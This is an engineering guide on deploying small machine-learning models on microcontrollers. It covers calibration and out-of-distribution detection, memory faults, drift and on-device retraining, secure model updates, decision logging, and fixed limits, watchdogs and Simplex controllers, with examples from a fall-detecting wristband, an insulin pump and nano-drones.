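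Calibration on clean data does not carry over to damaged data. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) tested image classifiers of four sizes on clean pictures and on pictures damaged by noise, fog, blur and similar effects. The largest was right on 89% of clean pictures and 25% of damaged ones, and its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.43. The smallest was less accurate on both, but its calibration error rose only to 0.28. A confidence threshold that worked in the laboratory can therefore fail on a device whose lens has fogged up.

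### Detect input unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data. A keyword recogniser trained on ten words still gives each of them a score when somebody coughs. The simplest defence is to reject answers with low confidence, which takes almost no memory or time. Another defence, which takes more of both, is to train several models separately and average their outputs, because the models tend to disagree on unfamiliar input. An early-exit ensemble averages outputs taken at several points, called exits, along a single network. Ghanathe and Wilton's design, QUTE, adds several small output layers at the end of the network. Each learns from a different early exit during training, and the developer then removes the exits.

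The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the probability that a correct answer to familiar input gets a higher confidence score than an answer to unfamiliar input, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Digits, against pictures of clothes | Ten keywords, against other words | Objects, against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of one model | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Several models | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
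| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The plain digit recogniser was almost always more confident about images of clothes than about digits it had read correctly. For keywords, the extra methods hardly helped. A specialised detector, G-ODIN, scored 0.95 on the house numbers but only 0.40 on the clothes, so a method that works on a larger network may fail on a tiny one.

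Ghanathe and Wilton also measured the size and speed of these methods on microcontrollers. On an 80 MHz chip with 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of working memory, the QUTE version of the image classifier fitted, but the ensemble of separate models was 1.9 KB too large and the early-exit ensemble was 270 KB too large. On a larger chip that could hold all three, QUTE ran in 47% less time than the separate models and 31% less than the early-exit ensemble.

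Using several separate models multiplies the flash and running time needed but not the peak memory, because the chip can run them one after another. Three copies of the quarter-width MobileNet would take 624 KB of weights instead of 208 KB. On the wristband, three models would raise average power from 1.5 to 3.5 milliwatts and cut battery life from 20 days to about 9. Running the extra models only after the first one classifies a movement as a fall would use very little extra energy, but would not catch an unfamiliar fall that the first model classifies as sitting down.

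A distance test compares the activations just before the output layer with the average activations for each class:

d² = (h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (hₙ − mₙ)²

Here the h's are the activations for the new input and the m's are the class averages. If d is large for every class, the device treats the input as unfamiliar. The quarter-width MobileNet has 256 such activations, so storing the averages for two classes takes 512 bytes and comparing an input with them takes about 512 MACs, while the network itself takes 7.5 million. A more exact version also accounts for activations that vary together, but it needs a table of 256 × 256 entries, or 64 KB at 8 bits, which is more than the network's peak memory. Some distance methods need a different network. Ghanathe and Wilton note that one of them, DUQ, increases the number of weights in a small image classifier tenfold. The simple test needs little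 enough memory and computation to try on almost any device, but the designer has to check with real unfamiliar recordings that it separates them from familiar ones.

These tests also raise false alarms. At one decision a second, a test that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary windows does so 864 times a day. The device should therefore hold back an action after a single rejection, but alert a person only if rejections stay frequent for some time.

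### Guard against memory faults and low voltage

Radiation, worn-out flash and low voltage can flip bits in a model's numbers, so even a correct model can give wrong answers. The effect depends on which bit flips. If the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight of 5 flips, the weight becomes 4, but if the highest bit flips, it becomes −123. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Quantisation therefore limits how much a single flip can change a weight, although one weight with the wrong sign can still change an answer.

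Low voltage is the most likely cause in a battery device. The processor's circuits slow down as the voltage falls, and at a high clock speed they may not finish a calculation in time. A cold battery makes this worse because its voltage drops whenever a motor or radio starts. Oído's wrong text at 240 MHz may have been this kind of error.

The basic protections are cheap:

- **Voltage:** most microcontrollers have a brown-out detector, which resets the chip when the supply falls below a set level. The designer should set that level above the minimum for the clock speed in use.
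- **Weights in flash:** a 32-bit checksum takes four bytes and catches any single flipped bit. At ten processor cycles per byte, checking 208 KB takes about 33 milliseconds at 64 MHz, less than one run of the wristband's model. The device can do this at start-up and every hour.
- **Working memory:** activations change all the time, so a stored checksum cannot protect them. Some chips have error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. Otherwise the device can run the model twice on the same reading before an important action and compare the results.
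- **The whole calculation:** the device can store one recorded fall and one ordinary window with their correct scores, and run both once a day.

Running the model twice on one chip catches a passing fault but not a damaged weight, which gives the same wrong answer both times. A second chip of a different kind would catch more, but Shin found that two healthy chips can disagree on about 4% of inputs when running an 8-bit model. The designer then has to decide what the device does when the chips disagree, or choose two chips that do arithmetic the same way.

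### Decisions to keep from the device

These checks reveal failed hardware and some unfamiliar input, but not a confident mistake on input that looks ordinary. Unless tests with real recordings show that the device flags most of its own errors, it should not make the final decision where a mistake does harm before anyone can notice and reverse it. This applies to unlocking a door, braking a treadmill and raising an insulin dose, unless separate fixed rules limit what the model can do.

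Relying on a small model's report that nothing is wrong can also be unsafe. If a care home stops its night rounds because the wristbands report no falls, every fall the model misses will stay hidden until morning. The wristband can safely buzz, save a recording or have a larger model check its result, and it can call for help after giving the wearer a chance to cancel.

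## Keep the device correct and secure after installation

Tests before release show how well a model works on data from that time, but the data change afterwards. Engineers use the word "drift" for changes over time in the data or the surroundings that make a model less accurate. For example, a wristband's sensor ages or its strap loosens, somebody lends it to a taller relative, or winter comes and people wear it over a sleeve. The model keeps giving answers, and no error message appears.

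The loss can be large for brain signals. In *BioTrain*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell from eight electrodes whether a person was moving their tongue or resting, then tested it on people whose recordings were not in the training data. It was right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. A second network, which distinguishes eleven eye movements, was right 78.1% of the time for new users, so the loss depends heavily on the signal. Each figure is an average over only five people.

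Smaller changes also matter when a device makes frequent decisions. If the wristband's specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.7% because its owner takes up tennis, false detections rise from 86 to 259 a day.

### Watch for drift

A device rarely receives the right answer, so it can't measure its own accuracy. It can track indirect signs of accuracy, such as the number of alarms the wearer cancels, the model's average confidence, and the share of inputs that the test for unfamiliar data rejects. A wristband that raised three alarms a day in its first month and twelve a day in its sixth has probably drifted.

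Some sensors allow a direct check. An accelerometer lying still should measure the Earth's gravity, 1 g. If it measures 1.05 g, the software can divide every reading by 1.05 without changing the model.

In *TinyAC*, Kalka, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose a software agent that looks for spikes, dropouts and gaps in the sensor data, switches off a faulty sensor and moves the device to a fallback. They think simple rules are enough for simple changes, but that subtler ones, such as new background noise, require adaptation on the device. They don't expect such an agent to cope reliably with changes its designers didn't foresee.

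### Choose a response

The table compares four responses to drift, using the quarter-width MobileNet that detects people in pictures.

| Response | What changes | Extra memory | Who needs the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model fixed | Nothing | None | Nobody |
| Adjust the threshold | One number | A few bytes | The device, for some cases of each kind |
| Retrain the last layer on the device | 514 numbers | About 3 KB of SRAM, plus the examples | The device |
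| Send a new model | About 208,000 weights | 208 KB of flash for a second copy | The manufacturer |

Leaving the model fixed is reasonable for a sensor bolted to one pump in a heated building, if somebody tests it once a year.

Adjusting the threshold takes very few of the device's resources but can go wrong unnoticed. Suppose the wristband raises its threshold slightly whenever the wearer cancels an alarm. The software receives every cancelled alarm but no report of the falls the band missed. The threshold can then only go up, and the band misses more falls each month while the wearer notices only that there are fewer alarms. The designer should set an upper limit based on the highest threshold at which the band still caught enough falls in tests.

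### Why training needs so much memory

A training step adjusts each weight w and each added constant b in a layer as follows:

w ← w − η × g × x

b ← b − η × g

Here x is the activation that entered the layer, g is the rate at which the final error changes with the layer's output, and η is a small step size. The forward pass computes the first layer's x first, but the backward pass reaches that layer last. The chip therefore has to keep x in memory until then, whereas during inference it can discard x early.

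For the quarter-width MobileNet, the inputs of all layers add up to about 257,000 numbers, compared with 55,296 at the peak of an inference. Training also usually needs 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers (*TrainDeeploy*, 2026). Saving these inputs at 32 bits takes about 1 MB, which is nearly 19 times the peak memory of the 8-bit network and about all the SRAM of the largest class C4 chips.

A full training step takes about three times the arithmetic of an inference, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass.

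### Reduce the memory for training

The second formula doesn't contain x, so a device can adjust the constants without saving activations. In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022), Lin, Zhu and colleagues used this to adjust the constants of the last 22 layers of one image network, but they adjusted the weights of only six layers, some of them partially. They used a search to choose the layers that most improved accuracy for the memory required. Their software also applied each correction immediately and discarded it before moving on to the next layer.

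In one study, training with 8-bit numbers gave an average accuracy of 64.9% over eight picture sets, compared with 73.3% at 32 bits, because rounding distorted the size of the corrections made to the model. Rescaling the corrections raised the 8-bit accuracy to 73.5%.

Together these changes cut memory from 303 MB with PyTorch, a standard training program, to 141 KB. Most of the 303 MB is PyTorch itself, so the more useful comparison is with full training on the microcontroller, which needed 20 to 21 times as much memory. A person detector trained in 206 KB of SRAM was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the same model trained in the cloud. Retraining only the last layer gave poor accuracy. The chip does not write to flash during training, so it keeps the adjusted weights in SRAM and loses them if the power fails, unless it has saved a copy.

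Wang and colleagues retrained whole networks on GAP9, a low-power chip with nine small parallel cores and 1.5 MB of main on-chip memory. Ordinary training processes eight recordings together because the network's batch normalisation step needs averages across all of them. They replaced it with a step that uses one recording at a time, and added up the corrections from eight recordings before applying them. This cut the memory needed by a factor of eight.

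| Tongue movement, new user | Accuracy | Peak memory | Energy per eight recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 50.8% | | |
| Last layer only | 74.8% | 0.19 MB | 16 mJ |
| Whole network, ordinary method | 80.0% | 5.36 MB (does not fit) | |
| Whole network, one recording at a time | 86.4% | 0.67 MB | 20 mJ |

Retraining the whole network took only a quarter more energy than retraining the last layer, because both run the full forward pass. A retraining session of 40 passes over 200 recordings took about eight minutes and 20 joules, less than 1% of the wristband's battery. The same person's signals also changed between sessions. With last-layer retraining, accuracy dropped to 62.4% in the second session before it recovered, while the redesigned whole-network method reached 84.8%.

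The recordings also need memory. At two bytes per number, 200 of these brain recordings take 6.1 MB, nine times the memory of the training step. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) uses the same chip to retrain a network that estimates distance from camera images, and stores data that exceed the chip's 1.5 MB in external memory. A device that retrains only the last layer can avoid this by storing the activations that enter that layer instead of the raw data. For the person detector, 200 pictures take 5.5 MB, but their activations, 256 per picture at one byte each, take 51 KB.

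*MemFLoRA* (Akbulut, Geier and Schlichtmann, 2026) leaves the original layers fixed and adds a small branch beside each one. The branch compresses the layer's input into a few channels using fixed random numbers, then expands it with weights the device trains. The device only has to keep in memory the compressed activations and one bit per output to record whether it was positive. In tests on recognising human activities, where the user, body location or sensor placement changed, this cut peak training memory by 94.9 to 97.3% compared with retraining the whole model. It was as accurate as other methods that add small branches, or more so.

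### Expect one change, or many

Most of this research assumes that conditions change once, at installation. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 70 works on learning in microcontroller-class devices and sorts them by three kinds of change. In the first, the data change once, for instance when a new owner starts using the device. In the second, the data keep changing, and old knowledge loses its value. In the third, the device must learn new things without forgetting the old.

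The smallest processors have 8 to 264 KB of working memory and either lack floating-point circuits or run at only 5 to 10 MHz. Almost every study on them handled only a single change. The exception corrects a motion sensor for heat. No study on these processors learned new things while retaining old ones. Across all processors, the only real application with continuing drift was sensor calibration. A wristband that relearns its owner's movements every season on a very small chip is therefore a research project, and a designer shouldn't promise it to customers.

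Pavan and colleagues also found that the stored examples often take more memory than any other part, yet many papers leave them out of their memory figures. Obtaining labels is an even bigger obstacle. Successful applications got them from a few examples supplied by the user, a second sensor, or a set sequence of actions during enrolment, or handled tasks that need no labels. None of these approaches readily works for falls, since it would be dangerous to ask an 85-year-old to fall repeatedly at installation.

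Devices that learn continuously can also run out of memory after installation. *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (Buschjäger, Gunasekara and Gomes, August 2026) tested seven methods that learn from one example at a time, mostly by building decision trees, on 13 data streams of 14,000 to 11 million examples. It found two kinds of memory failure. Two methods that maintain many trees at once were too big from the start, and their size hardly changed afterwards. No version of either fitted in 128 KB. Two methods that build one tree started small but kept adding branches, and their size grew by median factors of 7.4 and 5.9 between the first tenth of a stream and its end.

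A tree that takes 100 KB after the first month of a ten-month test would take about 740 KB by the end at that rate. A short laboratory test would miss this growth. Two compact methods stayed within 128 KB on all 13 streams, though they usually lost their lead in accuracy when more memory was available. Buschjäger and colleagues ran all the methods on server processors and did not count memory the same way for each, so the growth factors are more reliable than the absolute sizes. When a model outgrew its limit, they stopped its training and let it keep predicting. A device can do the same if it also reports that it has stopped learning.

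After retraining, each device runs a model that nobody has tested. The device should therefore keep the factory weights in flash, run the new weights on stored recordings with known answers, and return to the factory weights if the results are worse.

### Send a new model by radio

A manufacturer can test a new model thoroughly before sending it to every device. A device's hardware and software determine whether it can accept the model, and Bormann sorts devices into five upgrade classes on this basis.

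| Class | What an upgrade involves | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Impossible; the owner discards the device | The original model runs until the end |
| F1 | The device stops working during replacement, then restarts | No protection for minutes or hours |
| F2 | The device works while it installs the upgrade, then restarts | A short gap |
| F3 | As F2, but nobody outside notices the restart | Practically no gap |
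| F9 | The application changes without a restart | No gap |

Updating an F1 wristband can wait until it's on its charger, but updating an F1 insulin pump requires a plan for the time when it is out of service.

The time to send a model is

time = 8 × bytes / (bit rate × share of time in which the sender may transmit)

Sending a 250 KB model to a device takes 21 seconds over Bluetooth at 12,000 bytes a second. Over LoRaWAN at 5,500 bits a second, it takes six minutes of transmission, but if the sender may transmit only 1% of the time, the transfer lasts ten hours. At 250 bits a second, LoRaWAN's usual slowest setting in Europe, it takes 2.2 hours of transmission and more than nine days with the same limit. These times leave out packet headers and lost packets. At 200 bytes per packet, the model fills 1,250 packets, and if 2% are lost, the device has to request 25 again. It can record which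 packets have arrived in a 157-byte list, with one bit per packet.

The receiver uses energy throughout the transfer. If it draws 30 milliwatts, the faster transfer uses about 11 joules and the slower one about 240. The slower transfer would use 9% of the wristband's battery, which is more than the 190 joules reserved for the last alarm. The device should reject any update that would use up this reserve.

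Updates are much faster to send if they contain only what has changed. If the manufacturer retrains only the last layer of the person detector, the update is 514 bytes at 8 bits per parameter, which takes less than a second at 5,500 bits a second.

The device should write the new model beside the old one, so that it still has a working model if the transfer fails. On a chip with 1,000 KB of flash, a 300 KB program and two copies of the 208 KB model take 716 KB. Two copies of both the program and the model take 1,016 KB, which doesn't fit. A class C2 chip with 250 KB has to erase the old model first. If the transfer then fails, the chip has no model and must run on a simple fallback rule.

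A safe update takes these steps:

1. The device stores the packets in the spare space and checks that the file is complete and comes from the manufacturer.
2. It runs the new model on stored recordings and compares the scores with the expected ones.
3. It changes one small marker in flash to select the new model, so that a power failure leaves either the old version or the new one.
4. It switches back to the old model if it restarts repeatedly or fails its self-checks during a trial period.

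An update has to include the model's thresholds and quantisation scales as well as its weights, since new weights with old scales give wrong answers. The device should also reject updates with old version numbers, so that an attacker cannot resend a genuine old update with a known weakness. Manufacturers should update a small group of devices first, because a correction can fail, as Tandem's first did.

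### Leave room for security

Anyone who can replace a device's model can control what the device does, so the device has to check every update and command. These checks need flash for code, SRAM for keys and messages, and processor time. According to Bormann, class C0 devices generally cannot be secured or managed comprehensively. The manufacturer typically sets them up once with very little data. The ATmega328P is in this class, so it can run a digit recogniser but may be unable to protect the results from tampering. It shouldn't control anything dangerous over a network unless a more capable gateway protects the connection.

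In August 2025 the US standards agency NIST published Ascon, a family of encryption and checking methods for small devices. Its main method encrypts a message and adds a 16-byte tag that lets the receiver detect changes to the message. The working state is only 40 bytes, but the tag turns a one-byte answer into 17 bytes. Each message also needs a number that the device has never used before with the same key. If the device takes this number from a counter that returns to zero after a battery change, it will reuse numbers and weaken the encryption.

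With Ascon, the sender and the receiver share a secret key. If every wristband has the same key, a thief who extracts it from one can forge updates for all of them. The manufacturer should give each device its own key, or sign updates with a public-key method, which takes much more code and computation.

Bormann warns that if a device loses track of the time, an attacker may also make it treat a past date as the present, so that it accepts an expired security certificate.

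A device can also use machine learning to look for attacks, but the detector uses resources that the device's main job also needs. Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering IoT Security*, put a detector on an ESP32, a cheap two-core microcontroller with Wi-Fi, connected to a temperature and humidity sensor. They recorded its network traffic for 24 hours while a script launched attacks at random times. A 26 KB neural network reached an F1 score of 96%, and a decision tree about ten times as large reached 99%. One day of traffic from one device, with attacks that the researchers chose, is weak evidence of how well either model would recognise a new attack.

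In a test that flooded the device with traffic, the detector took up so much processor time that the sensor data stopped. Running the detector on one core and the sensor program on the other solved this, but a single-core chip can't do that.

The board drew 0.355 watts normally, 0.630 watts with a simple filter that rejects obviously bad packets, and 0.930 watts with both the filter and the model. An attacker could therefore drain a battery by sending suspicious traffic. At 0.930 watts, the wristband's cell would last 48 minutes. The designer should limit how often the detector runs, and let the device disconnect its radio and continue its main task during a flood of such traffic.

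### Record enough to reconstruct a decision

After an accident, somebody will want to know why the device did or didn't act. A useful record for the wristband fits in 16 bytes: an event number (4 bytes), the time (4), the version of the model and its settings (2), and one byte each for the model's score, the threshold, the battery level, the state of the sensor and radio, the action taken and the wearer's response.

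To check whether a score was correct, an investigator also needs the input, which takes another 3,000 bytes for ten seconds of movement. The table shows how long 64 KB of the microcontroller's flash and an 8 MB external chip could each store records before the oldest must be deleted.

| What the wristband records | Bytes a day | Kept in 64 KB | Kept in 8 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, one a second | 1,382,400 | 68 minutes | 6 days |
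| 86 alarms a day, 16 bytes each | 1,376 | 47 days | Over 10 years |
| 86 alarms a day, with movement | 259,376 | 6 hours | 32 days |
| One alarm a day, with movement | 3,016 | 21 days | Over 7 years |
| An hourly summary of 16 bytes | 384 | 170 days | Over 10 years |

Recording every decision in a 64 KB area of flash would also wear out the flash. The device would erase the whole area 21 times a day and reach 10,000 erasures, a common rating for microcontroller flash, in about 16 months.

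Alarm records don't cover falls that the model missed. The hourly summary should include the highest score that didn't trigger an alarm, and the device should save the movement data that produced each day's highest such score. That adds 3,016 bytes a day. If the wearer reports a fall that the band missed, the device should lock that day's records so new ones cannot overwrite them.

A record's timestamp is only as accurate as the device's clock. Bormann gives the error of an ordinary watch crystal as roughly one part in 10,000 to one in 100,000, or about 1 to 9 seconds a day, while the simplest on-chip clocks can be wrong by tens of percent. Ieropoulos and colleagues left timestamps out of their data partly because a counter in their ESP32 software restarts every 50 days. The event number preserves the order of records when the clock fails. The device should also write the record before it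 acts and add the outcome afterwards, so that a power failure during the action still leaves a record of what was attempted.

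## Decide what the device may do on its own

By this stage the designer knows how fast the model runs, how long the battery lasts, which mistakes the model makes and how the manufacturer can correct them. The right amount of autonomy still depends on the action, so the designer should list every action the device can carry out and decide on each one separately.

### Ask five questions about each action

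1. How long does it take for a wrong or missing action to cause harm? Safety engineers call this the process safety time. A wrong action and a missing one can have very different times, so the designer needs both.
2. How long does a person or a server need to respond? The estimate should cover the worst hour, such as three in the morning or a network failure.
3. Can somebody undo the action, and at what cost?
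4. Is there a safe state, a condition the device can hold without causing harm?
5. Can the device detect that it is wrong? The tests of the finished model give the share of its errors that it flags.

A device prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < process safety time

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, applies this condition to collision reflexes, force limits and brakes. It warns against using average times, because a correct command that arrives late can be dangerous.

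If a person or server can respond within the process safety time, and the device can wait in a safe state, the device should propose the action and wait for an answer. Otherwise, the device has to act alone or the designer has to leave the action out. Acting alone is reasonable if the action is easy to undo, or if a simple rule outside the model keeps even the worst action nearly harmless. The table applies the first four questions to the wristband and the treadmill.

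| Action | Time to harm | Can a person respond in time? | Can anyone undo it? | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help | Hours, if no call goes out | Yes, the wearer can cancel | Yes, with a second message | Buzz and report that monitoring has stopped |
| Inflate the airbag belt | 0.3 s, if it fails to inflate | No | No, the belt needs a new gas cartridge | Uninflated |
| Slow the treadmill | About 1 s, if it brakes hard | No | Not once the runner has fallen | Slow gradually to a standstill |

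The band can call for help on its own after giving the wearer time to cancel. The belt may also act on its own if its chip is fast enough and nobody takes more risks because they are wearing it, since a needless airbag inflation only uses up a cartridge and frightens the wearer. The treadmill needs a fixed limit on its braking.

Each resource limit can change these answers. Running the fall detector every ten seconds instead of every second saves energy but adds up to nine seconds to the time to detect. Switching the radio off between messages stops a relative from reaching the band. On the ATmega328P, the digit recogniser takes 2.8 seconds per picture, which is too slow for any hazard that develops faster. Memory affects the fifth question. A group of models that would have helped to flag unfamiliar input was 1.9 KB too large for one of Ghanathe and Wilton's chips. Even a safe state uses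 energy, so the wristband's budget includes a reserve.

### Put fixed limits around the model

The protection that uses the fewest resources is a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the actuator. If the treadmill's model can output any speed, the code can block every increase and limit decreases to 0.5 km/h per second, so a false alarm at 10 km/h brings the belt to a gentle stop in 20 seconds. This check takes perhaps 100 processor cycles, or 1.6 microseconds at 64 MHz, and a few dozen bytes of flash.

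Useful limits cover the size of an action, how quickly it changes, its total over an hour or a day, and the age of the reading it is based on. The designer should store these limits separately from the model so that updating the weights cannot change them.

Some limits have to combine several numbers. A drone that accelerates forwards and sideways at once may tip too far even if each acceleration is acceptable alone. If a and b are the two accelerations and A and B their separate maximums, the combined limit is

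(a/A)² + (b/B)² ≤ 1

If the maximum acceleration is 4 m/s² both forwards and sideways, a request for 4 m/s² forwards and 3 m/s² sideways gives (4/4)² + (3/4)² = 1.56, which exceeds the limit of 1. Dividing both requested accelerations by the square root of 1.56 gives 3.2 and 2.4 m/s², which just meets the limit.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) builds an ellipsoidal limit on acceleration into a network that steers a drone through mazes. About two thirds of the accelerations the network proposed broke the limit, but every acceleration the drone applied met it. In one maze, a network trained without the limit hit a wall at the first turn, but completed the route once the limit was added. In another, a network given the limit only after training stopped in a narrow bend, while one trained with it kept moving. Designers should therefore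 train the model with its limits in place, or at least test the two together.

### Restart a program that hangs

Limits in code do nothing if the program has stopped running. A watchdog timer is a counter in the chip's hardware that resets the processor unless the program restarts the count in time. Most microcontrollers already contain one. The designer sets the timeout so that

timeout + time to restart + time to reach the safe state < process safety time

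A slow model makes it harder to catch faults quickly with a watchdog timer. The ATmega328P's watchdog offers timeouts from 16 milliseconds to 8 seconds, each roughly double the last. The digit recogniser takes 2.8 seconds on this chip, so the program needs the 4-second setting, and a fault could go unnoticed for that long. Restarting the count after each layer of the network allows a shorter timeout. The watchdog can also keep counting while the chip sleeps, so a device that sleeps for a minute at a time has to switch it off or wake at least seven extra times during each sleep.

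Many programs restart the watchdog's count from a timer interrupt, a routine that the hardware starts at regular intervals. This routine can keep running while the main program hangs, and the watchdog then fails to detect the hang. The program should restart the count only after the sensor, model and actuator code have all finished.

A reset also wipes the SRAM. If an insulin pump keeps its running total of delivered insulin there, it will lose that total and may repeat the last dose. The pump should record each dose in permanent memory before delivering it. The actuator's circuit should also fall into the safe state when the chip sends no signal, as a spring-loaded valve does by closing. A watchdog cannot detect a model that runs on time but gives wrong answers.

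### Let a simple controller override a complex one

The Simplex architecture guards against wrong answers. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simple controller handles dangerous situations, and a monitor decides which of the two is in charge. Engineers first proposed the architecture as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it runs.

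The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still recover. For a drone flying towards a wall, the simple controller might just brake. It needs a distance of

v² / (2 × braking) + v × delay

where v is the speed. At 2 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, that is 0.7 metres. The monitor compares the measured distance with this number and takes over when it gets close. If the drone really brakes at only 3 m/s², because its battery is old or it carries a load, it needs 0.87 metres and hits the wall. If the designer assumes 2 m/s² to be safe, the drone brakes 1.2 metres from every wall and cannot use a narrow corridor.

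*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this trade-off for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The method computes in advance the conditions from which each of several simple controllers can recover, and the robot picks the set that fits its current situation. In experiments on a real robot, the system also kept a controller trained by imitation within safe bounds. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under 10% of the control period. The designer has to allow time for the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average.

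The same paper compares Simplex with alternatives. A safety filter corrects each command by solving a small optimisation problem, but for many systems nobody can guarantee how long this takes, and near a boundary the filter may switch on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Blending mixes the commands of both controllers, so if one steers left around a post and the other steers right, an equal mixture goes straight into it. A third method predicts all the positions the system could reach in the next few seconds, which is usually too much arithmetic for a small processor.

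The simple backup controller should share as little as possible with the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that two copies of the same software tend to fail on the same input, so the backup needs a different algorithm or a different sensor. On a microcontroller, the backup also needs its own flash, working memory and time in every cycle, even if it never takes over.

Overrides can also cause problems. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies small drones that learn to keep apart when satellite positioning is poor. Its safety filter used a simple rule based only on the current distance and closing speed. The rule was easy to check, but it intervened in encounters that the learned controller would have resolved without trouble, and it disrupted manoeuvres that take several steps. The designers had added the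 filter after training, and the drones could choose from only a few coarse actions.

### Watch the rules while the device runs

A run-time monitor checks whether the whole system is keeping its rules, for example that a car has stayed at least five metres from any obstacle for the past ten seconds. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, May 2026) describes such a monitor running on a Raspberry Pi 4 in the boot of an autonomous car. The monitor checked 60 rules 85 times a second during a two-hour, 87-kilometre drive and recorded 23 violations.

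The monitor met its 11.76-millisecond deadline in all 612,000 checks, the slowest of which took 11.09 milliseconds. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with one miss every 40 minutes. The monitor used 12.3 MB of memory, and the board drew under 4 watts.

| Device | Working memory | SENTIL's 12.3 MB compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone's microcontroller (STM32F405) | 192 KB | 64 times as much |
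| Large microcontroller of 2020 | 512 KB | 24 times as much |
| STM32N6 | 4.2 MB | 3 times as much |

At 4 watts, the wristband's battery would last 11 minutes, so SENTIL in this form suits a car, a gateway or a machine with mains power.

A microcontroller can still check simpler rules. A monitor that reports the margin by which a car has kept a rule over ten seconds may have to store every reading from that period. At 85 readings a second and four bytes each, that is 3.4 KB per rule, or 204 KB for 60 rules. A monitor that reports only whether the car broke the rule can store just the time of the last violation, which takes four bytes per rule, or 240 bytes for all 60. However, it can't warn that the margin is shrinking before the car breaks the rule.

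Rules about the future are much harder to fit on a small device. In a simulated drive, SENTIL estimated that the chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds had fallen to 94%, below the required 99%, while the car was still within its lane limits. To make such an estimate, the monitor must evaluate many possible futures, which a small chip can rarely do in time.

### Automated insulin dosing

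The Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is a small insulin pump, called a Pod, that the wearer sticks to the skin. A separate sensor on the body sends glucose readings by Bluetooth, and an algorithm works out a new dose every five minutes, reports Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA documents. The algorithm runs on the Pod itself and uses recent readings to control delivery, according to an FDA clearance letter dated 3 December 2025. The wearer can set the target glucose level between 110 and 150 mg/dL. The summary published with the letter lists machine learning as not applicable, which suggests that one of the most autonomous small devices in common use runs a conventional calculation.

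An insulin pump's process safety time depends on whether it delivers too much insulin or too little. Too little usually takes hours to become dangerous, while too much can do harm sooner and can't be removed from the body, although a wearer who notices in time can eat sugar. Because either error can be dangerous, the safe state is a partial dose.

When the Pod has received no readings for 20 minutes, it enters a limited mode in which it gives insulin at no more than the preprogrammed background rate, according to Innolitics. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. Glucose that is falling fast, at 2 mg/dL a minute, drops 40 mg/dL in 20 minutes, so after a much longer wait the algorithm would be working from a badly outdated reading. The Pod and the sensor can lose contact for ordinary reasons, such as radio interference or a position on the body that blocks the signal,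 according to the user guide republished on fcc.report.

Wrong readings are harder to handle than missing ones. The fcc.report copy of the guide warns that falsely high readings can cause severe low blood sugar and falsely low ones can suspend insulin for too long. It tells users to compare readings with their symptoms and switch to manual mode if they doubt the readings. The final safeguard against a plausible false reading is therefore the user, who may be asleep.

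A fixed limit can narrow that gap. The numbers here are illustrative, not any manufacturer's settings. Omnipod gives the example of a man who needs 50 units of insulin a day, about 25 from the automated system and 25 from doses he starts himself for meals and corrections. By a common rule of thumb, one unit lowers his glucose by about 1800 / 50 = 36 mg/dL. Suppose the sensor reads 250 mg/dL when his true level is 120. His glucose can fall by 50 mg/dL before it reaches 70, so the pump may give at most 50 / 36 = 1.4 units more than he needs. At three times his usual background rate of about one unit an hour, it would give two extra units an hour and reach that limit in about 40 minutes.

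Correcting a genuine reading of 250 takes 3.9 units, and a pump with this limit could deliver only about a third of that on its own. The designer could have the pump prompt the user for a finger-prick test before it gives the rest. A looser limit would treat high glucose better but do more harm when the sensor is wrong. Manufacturers differ in how much they let the device do on its own. According to Innolitics, Medtronic's SmartGuard, which also runs on the pump, automatically delivers correction doses as well as adjusting the background rate.

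US rules also limit which devices these controllers may connect to. The FDA created a category for the controllers in an order of 13 December 2019. The conditions, as quoted by Innolitics, allow a controller to command only cleared pumps and, unless the FDA decides otherwise, to use only cleared glucose sensors. The controller must also record malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. These conditions make its inputs and outputs predictable enough to test, regardless of its algorithm.

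### A palm-sized drone

The Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone, has much less time before harm occurs. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026), the drone was flying at 1.41 m/s when an obstacle appeared 1.5 metres ahead. A network on a GAP8, a low-power chip with eight cores for neural networks, estimated the probability of a collision up to 19 times a second, and the drone stopped 0.42 metres short of the obstacle. Computing used less than 1.6% of the drone's power.

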